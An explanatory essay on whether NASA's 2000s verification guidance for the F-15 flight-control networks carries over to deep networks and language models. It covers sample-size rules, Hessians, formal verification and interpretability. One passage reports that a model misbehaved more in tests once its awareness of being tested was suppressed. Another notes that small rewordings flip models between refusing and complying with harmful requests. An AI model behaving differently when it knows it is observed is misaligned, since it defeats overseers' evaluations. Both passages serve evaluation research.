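# Do NASA's 2000s recommendations for verifying neural networks apply to deep and general-purpose models?

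## What did NASA recommend, and for what kind of network?

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that it does what its users need. When NASA began to fly neural networks, it already had standards for verifying and validating ordinary software. Those standards suited the networks poorly, because a network's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. During the 2000s, NASA and its contractors therefore produced some of the first detailed advice on the problem. They had in mind a modified F-15 fighter on which small networks helped the flight controls compensate for damage. Many networks in use today are thousands of times larger and have no fixed list of tasks, so the advice may not hold for them.

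### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, wrote a neuron's output as y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the curve. For the F-15 network, f was the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly straight around zero and flattens for large inputs. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

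To train a network, developers feed in inputs for which they already have the correct answer (the reference output), measure the error, usually as the mean of the squared differences, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They repeat this until the error falls below a set limit or stops falling, or they reach the maximum number of rounds. Then they test the network on data not used in training. In the sample data that Mackall and colleagues printed, the training points include sideslip angles of 2, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees, and the test points fall between them, at 3.5, 6.25 and 8.75 degrees. The developers could test at any point they chose because a detailed simulation of the aircraft supplied the correct answer.

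The NASA documents distinguish two types of network. A pre-trained network has weights that engineers fix before flight. (Developers of language models now use "pre-training" to mean a first stage of training, usually followed by further stages.) An online-learning network keeps changing its weights, or even its structure, while it operates. Mackall and colleagues considered the pre-trained type easier to check because a tester can compute the expected output in advance and see whether the network's output is within the permitted error.

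They also summarized verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product". On the F-15, verification meant comparing a network's output with the specified error limit, and validation meant finding out whether a pilot could fly the aircraft with that network in the loop.

### The Intelligent Flight Control System

The aircraft was an NF-15B, the first two-seat F-15, dating from 1973. It last flew on 30 January 2009 (NASA, 2009). It had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, and a four-channel digital control system with no mechanical backup. The programme was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Mackall and colleagues counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight-control failures in the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths.

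In the first design, the pre-trained network was only a compact way to store and interpolate between aerodynamic coefficients that engineers already had from wind-tunnel data. Each coefficient describes how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to one variable, such as the pitching moment that each degree of tail deflection produces. NASA (2002) dated the first flights with such a network to 1999.

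The rest of the design corrected that network's values during flight. A parameter-identification routine estimated the aircraft's actual coefficients from sensor readings, and software compared these estimates with the pre-trained network's values for an undamaged aircraft in the same conditions. If an aileron jammed, the two sets would differ. NASA explained in a release on the flights that such a difference meant the system needed an update. The difference went to an online-learning network of a type called Dynamic Cell Structure, which divides the range of flight conditions into regions and holds a representative value for each. This network computed a correction, and a controller used the corrected coefficients to recalculate its feedback gains (the strength of its responses) ten times a second.

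A second generation dropped the coefficients. In *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, Bosworth called the first design indirect and the second direct, because the second fed the network's output straight into the control commands. (NASA's release instead applied "direct adaptive" to the first generation.) In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues described three separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw. Each used the error between the controller's target response and the aircraft's actual response, and its weights kept changing until that error shrank. The design needed no information about what had broken. The networks were tiny; Bosworth's diagram of the pitch network shows seven weights.

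The networks ran on a separate research processor. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes this processor as "single-string", meaning that it had no redundant copy. The engineers therefore limited the networks' weights and the commands the networks could send.

The 2006 flights gave mixed results. Two pilots flew formation and tracking tasks with simulated failures and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. When the left half of the movable tailplane was frozen at its trim position, one pilot's rating for moving the gunsight onto a target improved from 5 to 3 with the network on. When the same surface was frozen two degrees away from trim, the other pilot's rating for holding the sight steady in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6 with the network on. Bosworth concluded that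 adaptation had reduced the unwanted coupling between axes but had also introduced a tendency to oscillate, with the pilot and the adaptive system adjusting at the same time. All these ratings came from a single flight condition, 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75.

### Four documents, two subjects

NASA's recommendations come from several works that differ in scope. Mackall and colleagues finished the most concrete one in June 2002, four years before those flights. They added items specific to neural networks to each stage of NASA's existing process for ordinary software, from the contract to the final documents. The requirements have to state the type of network, the learning algorithm, the inputs and outputs, the acceptable error and the training set. The design checks cover the training data, the number of weights, the rule for stopping training and the smoothness of the output. The code checks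 cover the program that runs the network but not the training. NASA had split that program into modules so that testers could examine the inside of each one.

Validation then moves through four test beds, from a simulation on a workstation to the aircraft itself. Engineers resolve what they can on each test bed before paying for the next. They simulate the failure of every input, measure timing under the worst load and have pilots evaluate the result. For crewed missions, and for any programme costing more than $100 million, NASA's draft rules added independent verification and validation, in which the checks are repeated by an organisation that neither develops nor buys the software and has no stake in the outcome.

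An appendix by Johann Schumann covers the numerical problems of rounding errors, inputs of very different sizes, and training runs that stop too early but appear successful. Schumann acknowledged at the start that no standard methods existed even for pre-trained networks, and he offered starting points rather than solutions.

The 2005 survey by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, also has Schumann as a co-author but mainly covers a different subject, systems that learn in operation. They argued that such software behaves the same way whenever it is given the same inputs and starting conditions, so they dismissed the common worry that it is inherently unpredictable. They considered the real difficulties to be proving that learning settles on an answer, does so within seconds, and stays stable on the way. Their remedies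 include mathematical stability analysis, simulation tools that search for failures, and a monitor that estimates in flight how reliable a network's output is. They also warned engineers against using a learning system where a table of pre-computed gains would be enough.

The other two works came out of a contract. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility hired the Institute for Scientific Research, the company that also wrote the F-15's neural-network software, to develop a general guide. An early paper from that circle, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, put the problem plainly: testing a network on data similar to its training data was one of the few methods that anyone had. Taylor (2005), in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, collected the more promising techniques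 as a first step. (The volume carries a 2006 copyright date, although the hardcover came out in November 2005.)

In April 2007, Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published the guide itself, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*, which they presented as a supplement to IEEE Standard 1012-1998, the general standard for software verification and validation. It runs to 134 pages and draws on more than five years of applied work and a neural-network case study. Its chapters cover hazard analysis, training-set analysis, stability analysis, operational monitors and the extraction of readable rules from a network, then give guidance for the management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance processes. It has the broadest scope of the four documents, covering adaptive systems in general with an emphasis on neural networks. The 2002 report is the better source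 for the numbers behind the advice.

### A specification in numbers

Mackall and colleagues included a sample specification for a pre-trained network that had flown, and the problem it addressed was small. The network has eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle, and the deflections of the stabilator (the movable tailplane), canard, rudder and aileron. It consists of sub-networks that each use only three to five of these inputs. Mackall and colleagues noted that deciding which inputs each coefficient needed required a good understanding of aeronautics.

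The training data came from an existing aerodynamic database for the aircraft and was divided into 34 sets of roughly 500 to 100,000 records each. The sets cover altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to Mach 1.6, but exclude the landing configuration and the effects of thrust vectoring. If an input falls outside its permitted range, the software resets it to the nearest limit before passing it to the network. The developers narrowed the range of conditions for some sub-networks because their errors were too large or the sub-networks grew too big. According to the specification, no record survives of which sub-networks these were.

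The network had to run about 40 times a second on the aircraft's processor, using less than 512 KB of program memory and 256 KB of working memory. At four bytes per weight, 512 KB would hold at most about 131,000 weights, with no room left for the program.

In the report, Mackall and colleagues give two output counts without reconciling them. Their sample specification requires 44 output values. The network that flew approximated 26 stability coefficients and control derivatives, according to the passage on flight experience, and a separate appendix lists 26 by name.

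The permitted error depended on the aircraft and its controller as much as on the network. The largest error in any output may reach about 15% of that variable's range, which looks loose for a flight-control component, and the average error has to stay under 5%. (In one place the 5% applies to the root-mean-square error, which is a stricter test because it gives more weight to large misses.) The specification also requires engineers to double and then halve three of the most important coefficients and confirm that the aircraft still flies acceptably. At two flight conditions they disturb all eight inputs as well, for example by changing the angle of attack by up to two degrees in quarter-degree steps. If the controller tolerates a doubled coefficient, it can tolerate one that is off by 15%. Engineers could work out the permitted error because they had a good model of the aircraft and its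 controller.

### What the authors did not claim

The 2002 report concentrates on pre-trained networks. For networks that learn online, it gives what was then known about the Dynamic Cell Structure and leaves the rest to research in progress. The sample network flew as Class B software, NASA's category for experimental vehicles, in what the report calls a limited, "up and away" envelope (the range of speed, altitude and attitude in which an aircraft may fly). According to the report, the sample supplied only some of the information needed for a Class A system, the category for crewed flight vehicles in general. The second-generation tests covered a narrower range of speeds. Bomben and colleagues had planned for supersonic flight but dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources, and the final envelope ran from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and up to Mach 0.95.

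Even in the 2000s, NASA's advice did not amount to a certified method for learning software on passenger aircraft. Where it fails for a modern network, part of the reason may be problems that were already unsolved on the F-15.

### The recommendations and the three verdicts

The table groups the advice by what each part was meant to establish. Limited authority is less clearly a written recommendation than the others. Mackall and colleagues proposed clipping outputs that leave their permitted range, but the fuller scheme comes from how the team built the second-generation aircraft.

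| Recommendation | Form it took in the F-15 work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the network small and analyse its numerical behaviour | Fewest weights that meet the error limit; checks on smoothness, scaling and stopping | Mackall and colleagues |
| Show that the training data are sufficient | A size rule tied to the number of weights; coverage of the whole domain | Mackall and colleagues |
| Test on independent data across the full input range | Test points between the training points and along the boundaries | Mackall and colleagues |
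| State the conditions of use | Numerical limits on speed, altitude, angles and control surfaces | Mackall and colleagues |
| Fix the behaviour, or prove that learning is stable | Frozen weights, or a mathematical stability proof | Mackall and colleagues; Jacklin and colleagues |
| Estimate confidence during operation | A running estimate of the variance of the network's output | Jacklin and colleagues |
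| Limit the network's authority | Caps on weights and commands; disengagement when a command breaks the limits | Bomben and colleagues |
| Document the work and have outsiders check it | Records at each stage; reviewers with no stake in the result | Mackall and colleagues |

These recommendations are harder to apply to two kinds of modern system, for different reasons. A deep network has many layers, usually with millions of weights or more, and its developers train it for one task, such as recognising a runway in a camera image. It is far bigger than anything on the F-15, but someone can still say what a correct answer would be. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, is larger still, and people use it for many tasks that nobody listed when it was trained. Verification in NASA's sense starts from a specification, and it is unclear what the specification for such a model would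 be.

There are three possible verdicts for each recommendation. "The method carries over" means that engineers can perform essentially the same check on the new kind of network, perhaps with more effort. A good candidate is the 2002 report's check that no weight changed while the network was being loaded into the aircraft's computer, because comparing files works for a network of any size. "The aim survives but needs a new method" means that the question still needs an answer but the F-15 technique can no longer provide one. "Neither survives" means that the question depended on something the new system lacks, so a better technique would not help. The same recommendation can receive different verdicts for a deep network and a general-purpose model.

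## Which recommendations depend on the network being small?

Many of the 2002 checks require engineers to look inside the network to count its weights, follow its training or measure how its error responds to each weight. This was practical on the F-15 because the 512 KB memory limit kept the network below about 131,000 weights. Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters (weights and other learned constants), roughly eight million times as many. Some of the checks take no more work at that size, but others become impossible or meaningless.

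In the table, W is the number of weights.

| Check | What engineers learn from it | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest weights | The smallest network that meets the error limit | One training run for each size tried, and each run costs roughly W times the amount of data |
| Learning curve | Whether training has stalled, perhaps in a local minimum | Almost nothing, because training produces the error anyway |
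| Hessian | Whether training reached a true minimum | W² entries |
| Condition number | How hard the error is to minimise | About W³ operations for a full calculation |
| Sensitivity | How far each output moves when an input changes | Inputs times outputs, at every test point |
| Rule extraction | A readable summary of the network | One rule per neuron in the F-15's learning network, with a range for every input and output |
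| Exact verification | Whether a property holds for every input in a region | In the worst case, doubles with each added neuron |
| Code-path tests | Whether the program runs as designed | Depends on the program rather than on W |

### The Hessian and the condition number

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. Each entry describes how the slope of the error along one weight changes when another weight moves. A network with four inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output has 61 weights, counting one constant per neuron, so its Hessian has 3,721 entries. A network that filled the F-15's 512 KB would have a Hessian of 17 billion entries, or about 69 GB. Mistral Large 4 would have a Hessian of about 10²⁴ entries, or more than four trillion terabytes.

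In his appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues, Schumann used the Hessian to judge whether training had worked. At a true minimum, the error rises in every direction and all the Hessian's eigenvalues (the error surface's curvatures along its main directions) are positive. If some are not, training may have stopped on a flat spot. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A value near 1 means that the error surface around the minimum is a round bowl. A large value means that it is a narrow valley, where a step sized for moving along the valley is too long for moving across it. Schumann ran three search algorithms on a standard two-variable test function with such a valley. One reached the minimum, one stalled far from it, and one suddenly diverged.

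He acknowledged that the calculation required a lot of computation and suggested estimating the condition number from the diagonal of a factorised Hessian, but this shortcut still needs W² numbers. Engineers can now calculate the Hessian's effect along a chosen direction without writing out the matrix, using about as much computation as a few ordinary training steps. Repeating this lets them estimate the largest eigenvalues and detect directions so steep that training may become unstable.

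The smallest eigenvalues are a deeper problem. When a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data, some combinations of weights can change together without affecting the error. The curvature along those directions is zero, so the smallest eigenvalues are zero. The condition number then has no finite value, and the test for a true minimum fails even when training has gone well. Faster computers would not help, because both the test and its aim assume an isolated minimum, which such a network does not have.

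The F-15's training method depended on size in the same way. Its specification called for the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which solves a system of W equations at every step, and justified the choice by its performance on "medium sized problems". Developers of large networks instead use variants of gradient descent, which the 2002 report described as slow. They sometimes add approximations of the second derivatives that take little computation.

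By contrast, following Schumann's advice on scaling takes the same effort for a network of any size. He described a training run for the F-15's aerodynamic values that ended in "success" after only 100 rounds. The software stopped by default once the error fell below 0.001, and the target values were so small that almost any output met that threshold. Comparing the threshold with the size of the target values would catch this mistake in a large model too, as would watching the learning curve, which is still ordinary practice.

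### Why the smallest network lost its advantage

Mackall and colleagues advised developers to train on increasingly complex data until the network reached its lowest error with the fewest weights. They warned that a network with too many weights may perform poorly on data it has not seen. But they also noted that the smallest adequate network may need one very specific set of weights, which training may never find. A larger network has more ways to fit the data and is less likely to end in a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

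In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern, which they named double descent, that weakened the warning. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks when the network has barely enough weights to fit every training point exactly, then falls again as the network grows further, often below its earlier minimum. At the peak there is essentially one way to fit the data, and the function has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. A larger network can fit the same points in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. Later that year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in image classifiers and in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Near the peak, adding training data could increase the error.

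Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that none of this needs a new theory. A large network can represent a huge number of functions, but training favours those with a short description, and long-established bounds on test error can be based on that simplicity instead of the number of weights. In the same year Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for language models, whose training text usually contains more words than the model has weights. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, the bound on the gap between training error and test error shrinks as the model grows.

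The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how well a deep network will handle new data, so engineers have to test it on separate data. These results concern average error on data that resemble the training data. The F-15 specification also limited the largest error, which engineers can't determine from double descent or the newer bounds. They still have a practical reason to prefer few weights when the network must run on a small flight processor.

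### Limits on how fast the output can change

Schumann also recommended measuring sensitivity, the change in each output per unit change in each input. He trained a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons on 656 points from a surface with two flat areas and a steep transition between them, like the change from subsonic to supersonic flight. A map of the sensitivity showed a ridge along the transition, so testers could see where to concentrate. In the flat areas, he argued, one correct test result could be taken as evidence for a wide range of nearby inputs, provided that the network's output did not change abruptly between test points.

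A Lipschitz constant would replace that assumption with a guarantee. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 2, then moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2, wherever the input lies. Engineers can calculate a valid limit with little computation by finding the most that each layer can stretch its input and multiplying the results, but this limit becomes too loose to use as layers are added. Six layers that each stretch their input by up to a factor of 2 give a limit of 64, and a hundred such layers give about 10³⁰, even if the network's output never changes that fast. Finding the exact constant is intractable in general for networks of any real size.

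For a deep network that reads sensor values or images, engineers can get tighter limits by restricting the calculation to a small region of inputs. Such a region is harder to define for a language model, because its input is text and there is no natural unit for a small change of wording. Reviewers can still change the wording and count how often the behaviour changes. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor syntax changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. Such a count measures sensitivity on the prompts tested and gives no limit for other prompts.

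### Proving a property for every input

Exact verification goes further than any test in the 2002 report, because a successful proof covers inputs that nobody tried. The method became well known through ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used 45 small networks to choose turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs, one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A proof proceeds as follows:

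1. Engineers choose a region of inputs, such as every encounter in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower.
2. They state what the output must do there, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
3. They reverse the requirement, so that the solver searches the region for an input that breaks it.
4. The tool turns every neuron into constraints. The weighted sum is a linear equation. The neuron then passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero (a function called ReLU), which gives the solver two cases to consider.
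5. If the solver finds an input that satisfies all the constraints, it has found a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid checking most of them by first calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron over the region. A neuron whose sum is positive throughout the region has only one case. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the region, or separates a neuron's two cases, and checks each part.

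Guy Katz and colleagues published the first ACAS Xu proofs in 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which research teams run their tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 contest included 186 ACAS Xu problems and allowed 116 seconds for each.

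Levy and Perl claimed in 2026 that exact methods become intractable for networks "exceeding a few thousand neurons". The 2025 contest included much larger networks. The table shows some of the contest's problems, but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool succeeded on it.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the right class |
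| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advisories meet ten requirements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small pixel changes |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one and all of the pixel values |

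The contributors who prepared the CIFAR-100 problems made the set harder by removing images for which a basic bounding method could already prove the property. That method therefore produced proofs on networks with millions of parameters and at least 17 convolutional layers, which have far more than a few thousand neurons. These proofs are better evidence than the networks' sizes alone. On the contest's main set of problems, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082.

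Levy and Perl's claim rests on sound mathematics but is too strong as a description of current tools. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Current tools can verify large networks because they check only tiny regions of the input space. One benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving that a slight change to one photograph doesn't change its label gives little assurance about other photographs, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of aircraft encounters.

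Size also remains a barrier to verifying transformers. The contest's transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Mistral Large 4 has about 14 million times as many parameters. For the sentence classifier in the table, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the two-layer network that classifies those numbers. It does not show that every rewording of a sentence falls inside the box. Exact methods also need the model's weights, which an outside reviewer of a commercial model may not have.

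For large models, Levy and Perl propose sampling instead. Their method makes many random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often an error would occur. On ACAS Xu, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculations. The method's computing time grows with the time needed to run the model, so it can handle large networks. It estimates the probability of error under random changes and does not protect against a deliberate attack. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the confidence scores do not always follow a normal distribution.

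A reviewer has to check the verification tools as well. Kaulen and colleagues reported counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. They scored the VNN-COMP contest twice, strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth. One tool, SobolBox, had 55 wrong or unsupported answers under strict scoring and 437 with the tolerance, though its developer had already described its claims of proof as unsound. Schumann's warnings about rounding errors therefore apply to verification tools too. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that other software can check.

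### From extracted rules to interpretability

In the early 2000s, engineers on the F-15 project tried a different way of looking inside a network, by translating it into rules that a person could read. Darrah, Taylor and Skias did this in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* for the type of network that learned during flight. Each neuron in that network represents a region of the input space. For each one, they collected the training points closest to it and recorded the smallest and largest value of every variable. The result was a rule such as "if Mach is between 0.739 and 0.774, altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, and the two airflow angles lie in stated ranges, then the pitching coefficient is between 0.346 and 0.409."

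The rules gave reviewers something to compare with the requirements. For example, if engineers started the network from an unsuitable point, a rule could show a region that extended outside the permitted flight conditions. But the rules only approximated the network, agreeing with it 82% of the time on a standard set of 150 iris flowers. Darrah and colleagues could have described the regions more exactly, but they expected the result to be no easier to understand than the weights. A larger network makes that trade-off worse. A rule of this kind for VGGNet-16 would contain 150,528 input ranges.

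Interpretability research now pursues the same aim with different methods. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a more readable network to imitate part of a language model. Its units often correspond to recognisable concepts, and the researchers traced which units influenced the answer to a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found units for Texas among the intermediate steps to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those with units for California, the model answered Sacramento. For a reviewer, an intervention like this is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation, because it shows that the concept affected the output.

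In a smaller research model, the best readable replacement chose the same next word as the original in only about half of the cases. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The 82% for the iris rules is not comparable, since those rules chose among three flower types and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments. Still, both the iris rules and the readable replacement give a reviewer a description that sometimes differs from the network itself.

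Interpretability can also expose weaknesses in other evidence. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it suppressed internal activity associated with the model recognising that it was being tested, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. A reviewer could conclude that good test results depended partly on the model recognising the test. But to show that a model never behaves in a certain way, researchers would have to account for all of its relevant computation on every relevant input, and current methods are far from able to do this.

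Engineers who want to certify aircraft have sometimes left interpretability out of the argument. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) considers it useful for development and for investigating failures, but argues that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for certification to depend on explaining each one. It proposes judging the whole system by its measured performance instead. This approach is reasonable when engineers can state the task and sample its conditions, as with finding a runway, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model, whose users may bring tasks that no measurement covered.

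### Testing the paths through the code

The 2002 report also called for tests of every path through the software. In ordinary software, a path often corresponds to a decision, such as doing one thing if the landing gear is down and another if it isn't. Engineers can learn something about how the program decides by testing both branches.

A network's program has few such branches. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, applies the curve and moves on to the next layer. A single input can run nearly all of that code. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the same test would cover just as much code, although the outputs would be useless.

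Path tests were still useful for the code around the F-15 network. Before running the network, the program limited the angle of attack to 20 degrees if the aircraft was at Mach 0.85 or below, or at 25,000 feet or above, and to 14 degrees otherwise. A mistake in those conditions would have given the network the wrong input, and a path test could have found it. Path tests can find similar mistakes in the software around a modern model, but they still check only that software, not what the network has learned.

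The gap matters more now because DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests of those lines. Durand and colleagues pointed out that developers can't do this when the behaviour comes from millions of learned parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement. They proposed keeping records of the exact weights and of the data used for certification, and testing the finished model as a whole.

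### Small networks still in aviation

Some modern networks are small. For the 2025 contest, Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part such as a bearing or a pump. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the smallest would fit in the F-15's 512 KB and the largest would need about twice as much. Collins proposed the networks as a realistic case for future avionics, where they could help schedule maintenance or inform pilots during flight.

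This benchmark uses properties an engineer would recognise. Changing between 2 and 16 sensor readings by 5 to 40% must not move the estimate too far. When a reading shifts in a known direction, the estimate must move the right way. Other properties require the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs stay within theirs. The 2002 report's methods could have checked these properties only at selected points, whereas engineers can use a current tool to try to prove them for every point in the input region.

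Some control benchmarks cover the entire permitted range of states. The networks in one set have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and are built to certify that a controlled system stays within its safety limits. The tools have to prove this for every state within fixed bounds, using a model of the system's motion that the benchmark's designers built into the network.

The F-15's pre-trained network would suit this kind of analysis. Engineers could try to prove that each coefficient stays within its permitted range throughout the flight conditions. The network's few inputs all had fixed limits, and current tools can handle its hyperbolic-tangent neurons, although the proof would have to cover the digital approximation that ran on the aircraft. Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that exact tools did not scale to real aerospace models, but they were considering a camera-based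 landing system. Their objection applies much less to networks as small as the F-15's.

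## Can the training data still be shown to be sufficient?

For pre-trained networks, Mackall and colleagues gave the formula N > W/e for how much training data is enough. N is the number of training patterns (inputs paired with their correct answer), W is the number of weights and e is the allowed error. The inequality sign appears to be reversed in NASA's published scan, but the worked figure beneath it makes clear that, for a 1% error, N should be 100 times the number of weights. The data also had to cover the whole domain, resemble the inputs the network would receive in use, and include every variable that could affect performance. For landing, for example, those variables include flap setting and landing-gear position as well as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack.

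### One hundred records per weight

The network in the Hessian example has 11 neurons and 61 weights, so the rule requires 6,100 records for a 1% error, or 1,220 for a 5% error. At the 5% average error in the F-15 specification, training sets of 500 to 100,000 records would be enough for sub-networks of 25 to 5,000 weights, which seems reasonable for functions of three to five variables.

The 2002 report's reference list does not include the rule's likely origin, so the rule may have reached NASA through a textbook. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived almost the same formula and credited the rule of thumb to the engineer Bernard Widrow. There are 2ᵐ ways to sort m examples into two classes, and they argued that a network with W weights can produce only a tiny share of them once m is much larger than W. A network that fits that many examples is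 therefore unlikely to have done so by luck.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this capacity as the size of the largest set of points that a network can sort into two classes in every possible way. Baum and Haussler's limit puts the VC dimension of the 61-weight network below 600.

Their proof requires m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples, where N now stands for the number of neurons and ε for the error. For the 61-weight network and a 1% error, that is about two million examples, more than 300 times the 6,100 that NASA's rule gives. Baum and Haussler reached W/ε by dropping the constant and the logarithm. They called the 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and reported that Widrow's version seemed to work fairly well in practice. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any training method given fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distributions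 of data, although those distributions may never arise in practice.

The guarantee assumes that the training examples are drawn independently at random from one fixed distribution, and that future inputs come from the same distribution. It covers networks that give a yes-or-no answer and whose neurons output one of two values. The network must also get nearly all of its training examples right.

The F-15 network did not meet these conditions. Its training points came from a grid in an aerodynamic database, its neurons used hyperbolic tangent functions, and its outputs were continuous. Baum and Haussler only conjectured that similar bounds would hold for smooth neurons such as these. They also used e for the share of answers that are wrong, while the 5% error in the F-15 specification was the distance between an output and the correct value. So even in 2002 the rule could serve only as a planning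 figure, and the stronger evidence came from testing the network against the simulation.

### The rule applied to language models

Developers of language models count training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Published parameter and training-token counts are available for three open-weight models from 2025. The last column shows the error that NASA's rule would permit if each token counted as a training pattern.

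| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Error under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 6.7% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 0.5% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 0.03% |

The test ranks the models in the reverse order of their capability. SmolLM3 passes the 1% test by a factor of 37, while Kimi K2, by far the most capable of the three, fails it. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and counting just those would raise its ratio to 484, enough to pass. The rule doesn't specify which parameters to count.

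Passing would prove little anyway, because tokens are not independent examples. Each token in a document depends on those before it, and neighbouring training examples share nearly all of their context. Documents also repeat one another. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. Mackall and colleagues had warned that extra patterns with no new information only slow training, but a token count includes them all.

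Counting wrong predictions also doesn't suit language models. Several different words can reasonably follow most sentences, so no model could predict the next one correctly 99% of the time. Baum and Haussler's guarantee applies only to a network that already gets nearly all of its training examples right, which a language model predicting ordinary text does not. Finzi and colleagues' generalisation bounds for language models avoid this problem by putting an upper limit on the average prediction loss on similar text, but a model with a low average loss can still answer a particular question incorrectly.

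### Why the bounds are too loose to use

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Bounds based on the VC dimension need a lot of training data to be useful, because they hold for every possible setting of the weights at once, including settings that training would never reach.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) considers a network with 10,000 weights and assumes a VC dimension of about the same size. Keeping the gap below five percentage points would then require about 32 million labelled examples, leaving out a logarithmic factor. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, gives formulas for both a sufficient sample size and a minimum one. The table applies them to the same network at 99% confidence.

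| Basis | Examples for 10,000 weights and 5% |
|---|---|
| Minimum sample in the survey | 12,500 |
| NASA's rule | 200,000 |
| Standard bound without the logarithm | 32 million |
| Sufficient sample in the survey | About 390 million |

The survey's two figures differ by a factor of about 31,000, even though the calculation assumes the VC dimension is known exactly. NASA's figure is lower than the standard bound mainly because it grows with 1/e instead of 1/e². Baum and Haussler obtained the slower growth with a theorem that becomes sharper as the error approaches zero.

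Adding layers makes the problem worse. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives an upper limit on the VC dimension that grows in proportion to the number of parameters and to the square of the number of layers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many layers could therefore raise the limit a hundredfold, even with the same number of parameters.

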